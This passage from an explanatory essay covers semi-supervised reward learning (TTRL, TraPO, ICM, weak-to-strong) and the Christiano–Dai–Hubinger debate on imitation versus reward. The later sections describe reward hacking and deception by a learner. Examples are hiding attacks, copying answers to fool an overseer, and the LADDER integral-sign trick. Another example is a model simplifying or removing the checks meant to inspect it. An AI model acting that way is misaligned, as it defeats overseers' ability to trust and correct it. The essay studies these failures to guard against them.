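Labels can be scarce in two ways. An overseer with limited time might judge one episode in a hundred, chosen at random, so that the labelled episodes resemble the rest. Or people might be able to label only the easy tasks, as with transit plans and research questions. Most experiments have studied random scarcity, because researchers can create it by hiding most of the known answers in any dataset.

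### Robots and games

The earliest experiments used simulated robots. Finn and colleagues, who cited Christiano's 2016 post, gave their robots a reward in only some settings. Their algorithm inferred the missing rewards from successful attempts in the settings that had rewards, in a similar way to inverse reinforcement learning. The Atari and robot experiments with human feedback followed soon after.

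In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm entirely from recorded attempts. They trained reward models on a limited number of annotations or demonstrations and many unlabelled recordings. Although the reward models were imperfect, the arm performed far better than one trained by imitation and nearly as well as one trained on the true rewards.

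A simulator or a game can supply the true reward every time, so rewards were scarce in these experiments only because the researchers withheld them.

### Rewarding the most common answer

A language model can answer the same question many times, and the most common answer can stand in for a label. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this to train models on test questions without giving them the answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, and its reward rule is simple:

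1. The model answers a question 64 times, with some randomness so that the answers vary.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and counts how often each one occurs.
3. The most common answer becomes the estimated label.
4. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the estimated label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The model trains on 32 of the attempts by GRPO.

This resembles iterated amplification without the person or the subquestions. Every copy of the model attempts the whole problem, so a vote can correct occasional mistakes but not a mistake that most copies make.

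The table shows the percentage of correct attempts before and after training. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics contests, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
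| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.1 |

For comparison, Zuo and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on MATH-500 with the true answers, and the two learning curves were close.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 26 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22 per cent of the hardest, a suspiciously small difference. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens (word fragments) before training, with a limit of 3,072, and about 620 afterwards. The untrained model may often have run out of tokens before answering problems it could solve. Training raised its accuracy by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

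### When the vote is wrong

Suppose ten attempts at a problem give the answer 7 three times, 12 twice, and five other answers once each. The answer 7 wins the vote, so those three attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0. If each round of training triples the odds of the rewarded answer, they go from 3:7 to 9:7, 27:7 and 81:7, and the share of attempts that answer 7 rises from 30 per cent to 56, 79 and 92 per cent.

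The rewards are the same whether the correct answer is 7 or 12. If it is 7, three rounds have turned a weak model into a reliable one, but if it is 12, they have reduced the share of correct answers from 20 per cent to about 2.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next, and uses external tools to check answers before counting them. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead accepts the most common answer only when agreement is strong, so it would reject an answer that won with three votes out of ten. It also marks some answers as wrong without deciding which one is right. The problem is likely to be worst on hard questions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most common answer is not always correct, especially in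 complex reasoning, where most attempts may share the same bias.

Zuo and colleagues offer a reason why training can succeed even when many votes are wrong. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model's initial votes were right for only 37 per cent of the questions, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were right. When wrong answers are scattered, most of them also differ from the wrong label, so they correctly earn 0. In the example with 12 as the true answer, the five answers that occur once correctly earn 0 for this reason.

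The 92 per cent is not very reassuring, because only about 13 per cent of the model's attempts were right. A reward of 0 for every attempt would have been correct about 87 per cent of the time and taught the model nothing. The errors also affect the attempts that matter most, because every correct attempt earns 0 whenever the vote is wrong. Wrong answers are also less likely to scatter on a multiple-choice test such as GPQA, which has only a few wrong options per question. That may be one reason the Qwen model got slightly worse there.

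*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) analysed majority voting and other rewards that come only from the model itself, such as its confidence in each word. It concluded that all of these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences, which helps if its favourite answers are usually right and does harm if they are usually wrong. In the experiments, accuracy rose at first and later fell, though this fall was less likely with small datasets like those in TTRL.

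The AIME result fits this explanation. The trained Qwen model got 40 per cent of its attempts right, close to the 37 per cent of questions on which the vote had been right at the start. The model may mostly have learned to give its most common answer every time. But sharpening the answers to each question separately can't explain everything, because on AMC a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original votes. Practice on some questions presumably improved its answers to others, which changed the later votes.

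The model's earlier training also affects what it can learn from weak rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Models whose training reward quickly reached its maximum often gave correct answers with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests they had memorized the answers. Models did well on new problems only if they had first trained on written-out reasoning. Training on the same questions without the reasoning wasn't enough.

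### Adding a few true labels

A small number of true labels might show which votes to trust. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their method works as follows:

1. The model attempts each problem several times. An attempt at a labelled problem earns 1 if it gives the true answer, and an attempt at an unlabelled problem earns 1 if it gives the most common answer.
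2. After each pass through the data, the computer records the share of attempts at each problem that earned 1.
3. At first, the model trains only on the labelled problems, while the computer keeps records for all of them.
4. The computer then compares the record of each unlabelled problem with the average record of the labelled ones. The model trains on the unlabelled problems that match best, and these join the reference group.

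Suppose the average labelled problem goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. An unlabelled problem that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8 improves in nearly the same way, so its cosine similarity to that average (a measure of how alike two lists of numbers are, with a maximum of 1) is 0.999. An unlabelled problem that goes from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2 has a similarity of only 0.64, so the computer would probably leave it out.

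The popular wrong answer in the earlier example would easily pass this test, because its share rose from 0.30 to 0.56 to 0.79, which also has a similarity of 0.999. The initial training on labelled problems makes this less likely, because agreement on an unlabelled problem can then grow only through what the model learns from the labelled ones. But nothing corrects a wrong vote once it has passed. This method uses the labels to determine which votes count, whereas the corrected reward uses them to measure and offset the estimator's errors.

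The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests after different kinds of training.

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| 45,000 unlabelled, best of four methods | 38.3 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, best method without selection | 40.0 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6 |
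| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 |

Training on 1,000 problems with true labels gave a higher score than training on 45,000 unlabelled problems. Adding unlabelled problems to the labelled ones without selecting them hardly helped, and with majority voting the score fell slightly, to 39.2. With TraPO's selection, adding 3,000 unlabelled problems raised the score nearly as much as adding 3,000 labelled ones.

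The main claim, that TraPO matches full supervision with a tenth of the labels, needs some qualification. Yang and colleagues write in their summary that it outperformed the model trained with 45,000 labels on every test, but in their results it scored lower on AIME 2024 (24.3 against 25.1) and AMC (60.0 against 62.0). Labels beyond the first few thousand also added little on this task, which makes a method that uses a few labels well look impressive. The first 1,000 labels raised the average score by 20 points, while the last 41,000 raised it by 2.4.

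Other researchers use their few labels to train a reward estimator. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small classifier on a few labelled examples to predict whether a piece of reasoning is valid. The classifier then labels a large amount of unlabelled reasoning, a filter discards the uncertain cases, and the language model trains on the rest by supervised learning. On mathematics problems and questions about images, this method was about as accurate as using 10 to 15 times as many labels.

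Which problems are labelled may matter too. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) starts with unlabelled problems, selects the ones that would be most useful to label, and trains on those labels together with estimated labels for the rest. This is the active learning that Christiano described, whereas the other methods start with a fixed set of labels.

### Labels that fit together

Agreement between answers to different questions can also provide labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, had a model label a whole set of claims as true or false so that the labels fitted together. They call the method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for the set of labels with the highest score

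U = αP − I

For each claim, the model reads all the other claims with their labels and gives a probability for that claim's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labelled true. α is the weight given to P.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step the computer picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower U, to avoid getting stuck.

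For example, suppose the labels so far are "3 + 4 = 7 is true" and "5 + 5 = 8 is true", and the next claim is 5 + 5 = 10. The two claims about 5 + 5 can't both be true. If the computer relabels 5 + 5 = 8 as false and labels 5 + 5 = 10 as true, all three labels follow the simple rule that correct sums are true, which the model learned in its earlier training. Each label is then easy to predict from the others, so P is high.

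| Task | ICM, no labels | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Is this answer about a common misconception true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

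The last task is especially relevant because people are bad at it. Five people whom Wen and colleagues hired were right only 60 per cent of the time. A model trained on human labels would have learned from many wrong labels, whereas ICM brought out an ability the model already had.

ICM can also supply the reward for RL. In the first version of the study, Wen and colleagues used it to label 6,000 pairs of replies. They trained a preliminary reward model on these, used that model to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs, and trained the final reward model on the result. The final model was right 75.0 per cent of the time on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better reply, compared with 72.2 per cent for a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels for the same data. They then used each reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku for 20,000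 episodes. The assistant trained without human labels won 60 per cent of comparisons against the other. Both were much worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much longer training and won 92 per cent of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

The revised version used a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and 250,000 episodes. This time the two assistants were equal on average. The one trained without human labels did better on conversation and safety but worse on mathematics and programming, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. In both versions, another of Anthropic's reward models compared the assistants by scoring their replies, so the results don't show which replies people would have chosen after careful study.

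ICM can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance at predicting which poems this person would like. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such methods succeed when the original model is already a good approximation to whatever produced the data. A model could label transit designs consistently according to any one person's values, so someone still has to tell it whose values to use.

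### When only the easy tasks have labels

Suppose people can compare bus routes but not whole transit systems. However many routes they judge, they can't correct the estimator's mistakes about whole systems, so its accuracy on those depends on whether what the model learns from bus routes carries over.

One way to study this is to have a weak model supervise in place of people. In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The strong models could outperform their supervisors, and *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes this to the strong models' better internal representations of the task. On this account, the weak labels indicate which task to do, and the strong model already has much of the ability to do it.

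*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that this has limits. Its bounds on the strong model's errors depend heavily on the supervisor. The weak model has to perform well on new examples and be well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. The strong model's training also has to stop before the model learns to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. For tasks beyond human scale, the condition on the supervisor is the harder one to meet, because people may do little better than chance.

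Another approach trains a model on correct labels for easy tasks and tests it on hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured difficulty in seven ways, six of them based on people, such as the school grade a question was meant for. Models trained on easy questions often did relatively well on hard ones, sometimes as well as models trained on hard questions. Because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors, Hase and colleagues suggest that collecting labels for easy questions can be better even when only performance on hard questions matters.

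Later results are less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) measured difficulty by how models performed and found that training on only easy or only hard questions carried over poorly to other levels. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used RL to train 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on problems at five levels of difficulty. The models trained on the two hardest levels outperformed the others at every level of the test.

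Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "hard". A question can be hard for people but easy for a model, like the one about blog posts. Easy labels might be enough there, because they only have to show the model what people want. If a question is also hard for the model, the model needs a new ability, which easy examples may not teach. The missing labels are for questions that people find hard, so Hase and colleagues' measures fit the problem better. But some tasks beyond human scale will be hard for both people and models.

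It also matters whether a hard task is just a longer version of an easy one. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on problems that can be drawn as graphs with up to 14 points and links in total, then tested them on larger ones. Every training method except plain supervised learning helped on the larger problems, and GRPO helped most. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, training gave almost no benefit and sometimes made performance worse. A transit system differs from a bus route in more than size, because its routes compete for passengers and depend on each other's timetables.

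Labels can also be missing for a whole subject. Yang and colleagues used TraPO to train a model on 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects. On three tests outside mathematics, the model averaged 56.9. Training with true labels for all 2,000 problems gave an average of 57.8, and the best method without any labels gave 53.4. This is encouraging, but the problems in the other subjects weren't necessarily harder, and they still had definite answers to vote on.

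### Tests designed to be unfair

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that most datasets make learning without labels easier than it would be in practice. They built harder datasets and tested methods that use no labels, methods that use labels only for an easy task, and combinations of the two. These combinations resemble semi-supervised learning, except that the labelled and unlabelled examples differ in difficulty.

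The first change was to add something more noticeable than the truth. The model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt said that a fictional character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another test, political statements could be sorted by accuracy or by whether they were left-wing or right-wing. Most methods found the political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. A person who couldn't check the statements might not notice the mistake, because the labels would still be consistent.

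The second change was to make the examples unbalanced. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have examples of harmless ones, so some training sets contained 99 or 100 per cent harmless commands. The third change was to mix mathematics problems with claims about political values, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the values.

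No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining methods or sets of predictions helped only partly. The experiments used Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so newer reasoning models might do better. But if there were several consistent ways to sort the claims, a more capable model would still have to determine which one people had in mind.

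### The use of hidden answers

In all these studies of language models, the correct answers were known, but a careful design keeps them out of training. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026), for example, the model generates and filters its own answers to unlabelled questions, and the researchers use the correct answers only afterwards, to check how many of its accepted answers were right. The table shows how five of the studies used the hidden answers.

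| Study | True labels used by the method | What the hidden answers were for |
|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | None | Scoring; training a comparison model |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 or 4,000 | Scoring; training comparison models; checking the selection rule |
| Wen and colleagues | None | Scoring; training comparison models |
| Hase and colleagues | Easy questions only | Scoring; training comparison models on hard questions |
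| Canavan and colleagues | None, or an easy task only | Scoring; choosing settings for some methods |

The last row shows how a method that supposedly uses no answers can still depend on them. Some of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested look for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones. These methods don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers chose the end that gave the better score. They also picked the layer of the network where one method had worked best on the original mathematics problems. Both choices used only a little information, but it wouldn't be available for a task that no one can label. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge this for the test answers. Wen and colleagues avoided one such problem by setting α according to how quickly the search progressed, without checking any answers.

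A more basic limitation of majority voting is that it needs short final answers that a program can compare. He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable rule for voting. Sixty-four essays on housing policy would probably have sixty-four different conclusions, and a vote on a single question, such as whether to introduce rent control, would mostly show which view was common in the training data.

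The weak-to-strong, easy-to-hard and ICM results are the most relevant to tasks that nobody can label, because those methods don't need true labels for the task itself. They suggest that a model can sometimes do what people can't teach it, if it already has the ability and the intended task is the most obvious one. The blog-post test is closest to the real problem because people couldn't do it well, but the bloggers' own information supplied the correct answers, and there is no such independent record for judging a transit plan.

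TraPO and the studies with few random labels would become relevant if an amplified overseer could judge even a small random sample of the hard tasks, because those judgements could serve as the few labels. This could save many human judgements, since even a claim about one film review took Ought dozens of them. In these experiments, however, the labels came from datasets with known answers rather than from an amplified overseer, and they were far more reliable than the judgements in Ought's experiment.

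## Training by reward compared with training by imitation

In the distillation step, the model X can learn to copy the amplified system's answers, or it can write its own answers and receive a reward when the amplified system rates them highly. The 2018 puzzle experiments used imitation, while ALBA uses reward, and Ought moved towards reward when it switched to judging complete answers.

For the puzzles, the choice between imitation and reward made little difference. A one-number answer either matches the amplified system's answer or doesn't, so a reward for matching would have taught X much the same thing as imitation. But X will almost never match a ten-page comparison of two transit designs word for word, and the two methods tend to produce different kinds of imperfect answers.

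### A learner too weak to copy

Christiano illustrates how imitation can fail with a robot that learns to build towers of blocks from an expert. The expert stacks the blocks quickly, and 99 per cent of the expert's towers stay up. The robot is less skilful, so its tower always falls when it works quickly, but it could build a stable one by working slowly. A reward for standing towers would teach it to slow down. Imitation probably wouldn't, because the expert never works slowly but does work quickly and fail in 1 per cent of attempts. A fast failure therefore resembles the expert's behaviour more closely than a slow success does.

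A learner can also be in this position because its network is too small, it has too little training data, or its training got stuck on a mediocre method.

The problem is hard to avoid with amplification because the amplified system improves whenever X does, while X's network stays the same size. Wei Dai, who questioned Christiano about the choice in several online discussions, pointed out that X must eventually run out of capacity if the rounds continue. Christiano shared this worry and said that his case against imitation mostly concerned copying an amplified system.

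When X can't copy everything, it matters which parts it gets wrong. The usual training objective for text barely reflects this, because it penalizes X according to the probability X gave to each word of the teacher's answer. Suppose X gives even odds to "first" and "second" in the sentence that recommends a design, and to "large" and "big" in a description of a station. The penalty is log 2, or about 0.69, in both places. A small X could therefore learn the layout, style and most of the sentences of a good report and still recommend the wrong design half the time. A reward for the quality of the whole report would depend heavily on whether X wrote "first" or "second".

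A better measure of closeness would help, but it would have to reflect which differences matter, and demonstrations alone don't reveal that. An expert who always builds a perfect tower quickly never shows whether a short, stable tower is better than a tall, shaky one.

Dai suggested the teacher could simplify its answers, as adults do for children. It could make the material harder until the learner stopped making progress, then go back and try another way. Christiano had already considered simpler demonstrations and thought they might be harder to produce than good answers, because the teacher would need to understand in detail what the learner can and can't do. He proposed "meeting halfway", in which a second model learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the expert uses that model's output to act more like the learner. He wasn't sure this could work.

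### An overseer that knows less about the answer

Training by reward needs an overseer that can tell good answers from bad ones. In Christiano's example of how this can fail, a learner that has to draw an original picture instead copies an existing one and changes a few details. Even a much more intelligent overseer may not notice, because the learner needs to look at only one picture to copy it, while the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying.

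There is an exact condition under which this problem disappears. Let V be the true quality of an answer and R the overseer's rating, which is its best estimate of V from everything it knows. If the overseer knows everything the learner knows, then

E[R | what the learner knows] = E[V | what the learner knows]

where E means the expected value. The learner then earns the highest expected rating by giving the answer it has most reason to think is best. This can fail as soon as the learner has one relevant piece of information that the overseer lacks.

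Suppose excellent original pictures are worth 0.9 and copies are worth 0. The overseer believes that 5 per cent of the excellent-looking pictures are copies, so it gives each of them 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The learner's own drawings are mediocre, and the overseer correctly rates them at 0.7. The learner therefore gets more reward for copying, even though it has the information that shows the picture is a copy. If the overseer later realizes that 90 per cent of the excellent-looking pictures are copies, it will give them all 0.09. The learner will then get less reward for either a copy or an excellent original than for a mediocre drawing.

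A transit report could have a similar flaw. X might repeat a cost estimate it memorized from another city's report and present it as a new calculation. An overseer that treated this as independent support for the older estimate would become too confident in both estimates.

Christiano's main response is to let the overseer see how X produced its answer. This is easy if X looked up a document during the task, because the computer can record what X read. It is much harder if X memorized the material in training, because the memory is spread across the network's weights. X could learn to write explanations that point out similarities between its answer and its training data, but an explanation that reveals copying lowers the rating. A single reward for high ratings would therefore discourage the most useful explanations, and Christiano thought training X both to earn high ratings and to write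 useful explanations would need a new approach.

Imitation can have the same weakness. In one common method, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's work from the learner's, and the learner receives a reward when the discriminator mistakes its work for the expert's. The discriminator may be no better at spotting a copied picture than the overseer was. It also can't examine the learner's internal workings, because these would reveal whose picture it was. In the 2018 experiments, X was instead trained to predict the amplified system's answers directly, which avoids this problem but treats important and unimportant words alike.

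Dai asked why originality in art should matter so much for safety. Christiano gave a more serious example, in which the learner defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer might see every bit that crosses the network and still miss the sequence that lets an attacker in. If the overseer gives a high reward whenever the system appears not to have been attacked, the learner can earn it by preventing attacks or by hiding them.

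Dai then suggested that the overseer give a low rating to any action it didn't understand. This might limit the learner for a while, but further amplification would produce a better overseer. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. A learner that could never take them would fall behind less cautious systems. By the time amplification enabled the overseer to understand those actions, the learner would have found more sophisticated ones. The overseer also can't easily separate the actions it understands from the rest, because it understands only some of the consequences of almost every action.

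X could know more than its overseer, even though the overseer is a system made of several copies of X and a person. Christiano explains that training adjusts X on an enormous number of examples, from which X may pick up patterns that nobody has put into words. The overseer can study the same examples, but its step-by-step method may not find every pattern that X has absorbed. This kind of skill also makes some reasoning hard to split into parts.

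### Answers chosen for their ratings

ALBA relies on what can be called an oversight lemma. Roughly, a learner trained to maximize an overseer's ratings will behave well if the overseer recognizes good behaviour and is more capable than the learner.

The lemma requires the overseer to be right about the action that training selects, which is much harder than being right about a typical action. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains something that makes the overseer give it full marks. The overseer rates all the others correctly, and none of them gets full marks. It is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but the table shows how often the top-rated answer is worthless.

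| Answers tried | Chance that the top-rated answer is worthless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

Over many episodes, reinforcement learning makes highly rated kinds of answer more common, which has a similar effect to picking the best of 10,000 answers. If the amplified system itself gave a worthless answer that would impress the overseer to one in 1,000 questions, a good imitator would do so about as often. Imitation wouldn't make those answers more common just because they impress the overseer.

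Christiano hoped that an overseer could catch such answers if it was smarter than the learner and could see some of the learner's reasoning. It might notice the learner planning to deceive it and focus on that deception. Dai objected that the learner's reasoning could be about an unrelated subject and happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement, so an overseer looking for bad intentions would find none. Training would then reinforce that reasoning because it received a high reward. A simple example is the early LADDER models that were rewarded for returning the integral sign. A model could stumble on that trick without any idea of how the checker worked.

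Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern and suggested inspecting the model itself throughout training. Training changes a model in small steps, so a trick that fools the overseer should take many steps to develop. An amplified version of an earlier model could examine later versions for signs of the trick, and training could restart from a version saved before it appeared. If a developer had saved 1,000 versions of the model, a binary search could find the last one without the trick in about ten inspections.

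Hubinger also thought the overseer could tolerate uncertainty, because it could reject any model whose workings it couldn't follow and train that model to be more transparent. He expected the most worrying attacks to come from a capable model rather than from the training process, which is much less intelligent.

Dai wasn't convinced, because a crude training process with enough computing power might eventually find every flaw, and future training processes might not be crude. Some might find the end point of a series of small steps and jump straight to it, leaving no intermediate models to inspect. The overseer is also weak in the earliest rounds. To address this, Hubinger proposed relying on people with good tools for looking inside simple models. He thought sudden jumps were unlikely, but said that what the inspector should look for was still a very open question.

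One of Christiano's suggestions was to keep X close to an imitation of the amplified system. In quantilization, one version of this idea, X samples many answers from the imitator and picks one at random from, for example, the top-rated tenth, instead of always taking the best. In the earlier example, worthless answers make up 0.1 per cent of the whole, so they can make up at most 1 per cent of that tenth, however many answers X samples. But X also gives up the very best answers. Dai asked how cautious the method would have to be and how much performance this would lose, and nobody in the exchange gave a figure.

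Christiano's larger point was that developers have to fix the overseer's flaws anyway. A competitive system needs to search through many possible actions for the one with the highest estimated value, and a flawed estimate will mislead that search too. The amplified system also does some searching, because the people in it do. Dai thought those searches were safer, because the overseer can adapt each one to the situation and decide how many options to consider. The table supports both views. Even a search through 16 answers makes the worthless one 16 times as likely, but it is far less dangerous than a training process that tries millions.

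### Whether the learner needs a reward

Dai also asked Christiano what reward would add. People usually choose RL over imitation because they have no demonstrations, because judging an answer takes less effort than demonstrating one, or because they want the learner to outperform its teacher. None of these reasons seemed to apply, since the amplified system can demonstrate answers at the level X is supposed to reach.

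Christiano answered that a safe method has to compete with unsafe ones. If RL added nothing, developers could use imitation and stop worrying about flaws in the reward. But if RL added a lot, a safe system that was trained without it would lose to systems that used it. He thought even a tenfold slowdown from an expensive overseer could be a small loss compared with giving up RL, depending on how well RL works. The block tower example also weakens Dai's third point, because the amplified system can demonstrate an excellent answer, but X may need to find a different one that is within its abilities.

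Dai then asked whether semi-supervised RL could compete with ordinary RL. Labelling fewer episodes reduces the overseer's work, but Dai was concerned about how much the learner has to compute. A system trained on a simple reward, such as winning a game, can learn a fast, accurate internal version of the reward and use it to compare many possible actions. A system trained on an overseer's complicated judgement would need a large internal model of the overseer. If each comparison took 100 times as much computation, a system that could otherwise consider 1,000 actions could consider only ten. The large model would also leave less of the network for good rules of thumb about which actions to try.

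This objection is strongest when the simple reward is what people want, as in chess. For a transit plan, the competing system might consider 1,000 designs and pick the one with the most boardings, while the slower system considers ten and picks the most useful. The plan with the most boardings might make passengers change buses more often, because each change counts as another boarding. The first system might still be more successful commercially, at least until passengers noticed the extra changes.

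Another reader of Christiano's posts doubted that a few evaluations contain enough information to identify the true reward. TraPO's results are encouraging, since training with 1,000 labelled mathematics problems gave most of the benefit of training with 45,000. But the true reward there was whether the final answer was right, which is much simpler than a judgement about a city's transport.

Christiano still favoured reward when he returned to the subject after language models had become far more capable. He recommended process-based RL, in which the overseer evaluates a proposed action before anyone carries it out, perhaps after reading a justification or consulting other AI systems. The reward doesn't depend on what the action later achieves. For example, a learner that proposes a plan for a new bus line is rewarded according to the overseer's opinion of the plan, so it gains nothing by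 tampering with next year's passenger counts.

He thought process-based RL was about as safe as imitation and more likely to be competitive. He believed that imitation significantly impairs performance, and guessed that process-based RL might reduce the chance of a fatal loss of competitiveness by 30 per cent compared with imitation alone. He had not been persuaded by any of the arguments that process-based RL was less safe. But he said he would quickly change his mind if it made a model of a given ability more likely to behave well in training while secretly pursuing another goal.

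A critic in that discussion preferred to improve performance by letting models reason in writing and split up problems, and to train only by imitation. The critic also questioned whether the overseer's evaluation really comes before any consequences. If an overseer talks through a plan with a large group of people and AI systems, the plan already affects that conversation, and it could earn a high rating by doing so even if nobody ever built the bus line. Process-based RL can therefore still reward persuasion, even though it removes the reward for changing the outside world.

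The two also disagreed about which risk to take for better performance. The critic preferred to train a larger model by imitation, while Christiano preferred to train a smaller one with process-based RL because he worried more about size. He also thought a rule against RL would be hard to define. A developer could follow it and still have an imitator search for answers that a second model rates highly, or train the imitator on its own best-rated answers, as in expert iteration. Both methods select answers by their ratings, so both can exploit flaws in whatever supplies the ratings.

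### Hubinger's comparison

In 2020, Hubinger assessed a set of proposals for safe AI that included imitative amplification, in which X copies the amplified system, and approval-based amplification, in which X maximizes the amplified system's approval. He treated what X is trained to do and the risk that X acquires some other goal as separate problems.

Imitation has the simpler target, because perfect copying in every round would lead to HCH, the infinite tree of people. Perfect training on approval would lead towards the answers that HCH rates most highly. These may be better than anything HCH would write, but they may also include answers that fool HCH. Trusting either method therefore requires trusting what HCH would ordinarily say, and trusting approval also requires confidence that the model can't produce an answer that would mislead HCH.

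William Saunders, who worked at Ought, thought approval could be a safe target too, but admitted he had not yet fully argued why it wouldn't fail. He leaned towards imitation where possible. Approval had a practical advantage for experiments with people, because the trees were smaller and experts could study the whole problem while the judges saw only parts of it.

Hubinger expected approval to make training more efficient. Judging behaviour is generally easier than producing it, so he thought a person's approval should be a richer training signal than an automatic measure of how closely X has copied the amplified system. This isn't obvious for written answers, because a demonstration of 1,000 words shows X what to write at 1,000 points, while a score from zero to ten carries at most about 3.5 bits of information. But the score applies to X's own answer, including mistakes that the amplified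 system would never make and therefore never demonstrates how to avoid.

Hubinger thought that how well imitation could compete would depend on how capable HCH is and how many resources it takes to inspect the models. He wanted inspection whichever method supplied the answers, because he expected that a model could acquire goals of its own that deceiving people would help it achieve, even if its training never directly rewarded deception. He was more sceptical than Christiano of replacing imitation with reward. Dai was also more optimistic about a system that learned its answers by imitation and used rewards only to make the model easier to inspect, since any gaming would then be limited to the inspection.

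But imitation doesn't guarantee that the amplified system inspecting a model is more capable than the model. The model is trained to copy that system, but could turn out weaker or stronger than it. A reader raised a related problem: if the amplified version of a new model checks that same model, the model might simplify or remove the checks. Hubinger answered that the amplified system still includes a person. This offers limited reassurance, because he also expected the person to drop out fairly early, once the model had learned to split questions properly.

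### Copying and preferences under unreliable supervision

The debate about flawed overseers was mostly theoretical, but researchers can study part of it by deliberately using poor teachers and judges. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used small language models to supervise larger ones. The tasks had known answers or reference answers, so the researchers could measure how much the poor supervision mattered.

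| Task | Supervisor | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
| School mathematics | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| Database queries | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B |
| Following instructions safely | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |

The numbers in the model names give their sizes in billions of parameters. In each pair, the learner first trained on the supervisor's example answers. It outperformed the supervisor on every task, as strong models did in the earlier weak-to-strong experiments. But it also learned some of the supervisor's mistakes and did much worse than the same model trained on correct answers.

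A version of the supervisor then chose the better of two answers from the learner, and the learner trained on those choices by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. It has the same goal as RL with a learned reward, but doesn't use a separate reward model. Several rounds of DPO brought little or no improvement, and in some cases performance fell.

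To find out why, Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable judge with one that checked the mathematics answers against the correct ones. DPO then improved the learner even when it had started from unreliable examples, so training on preferences with a good judge can undo the harm done by a poor teacher.

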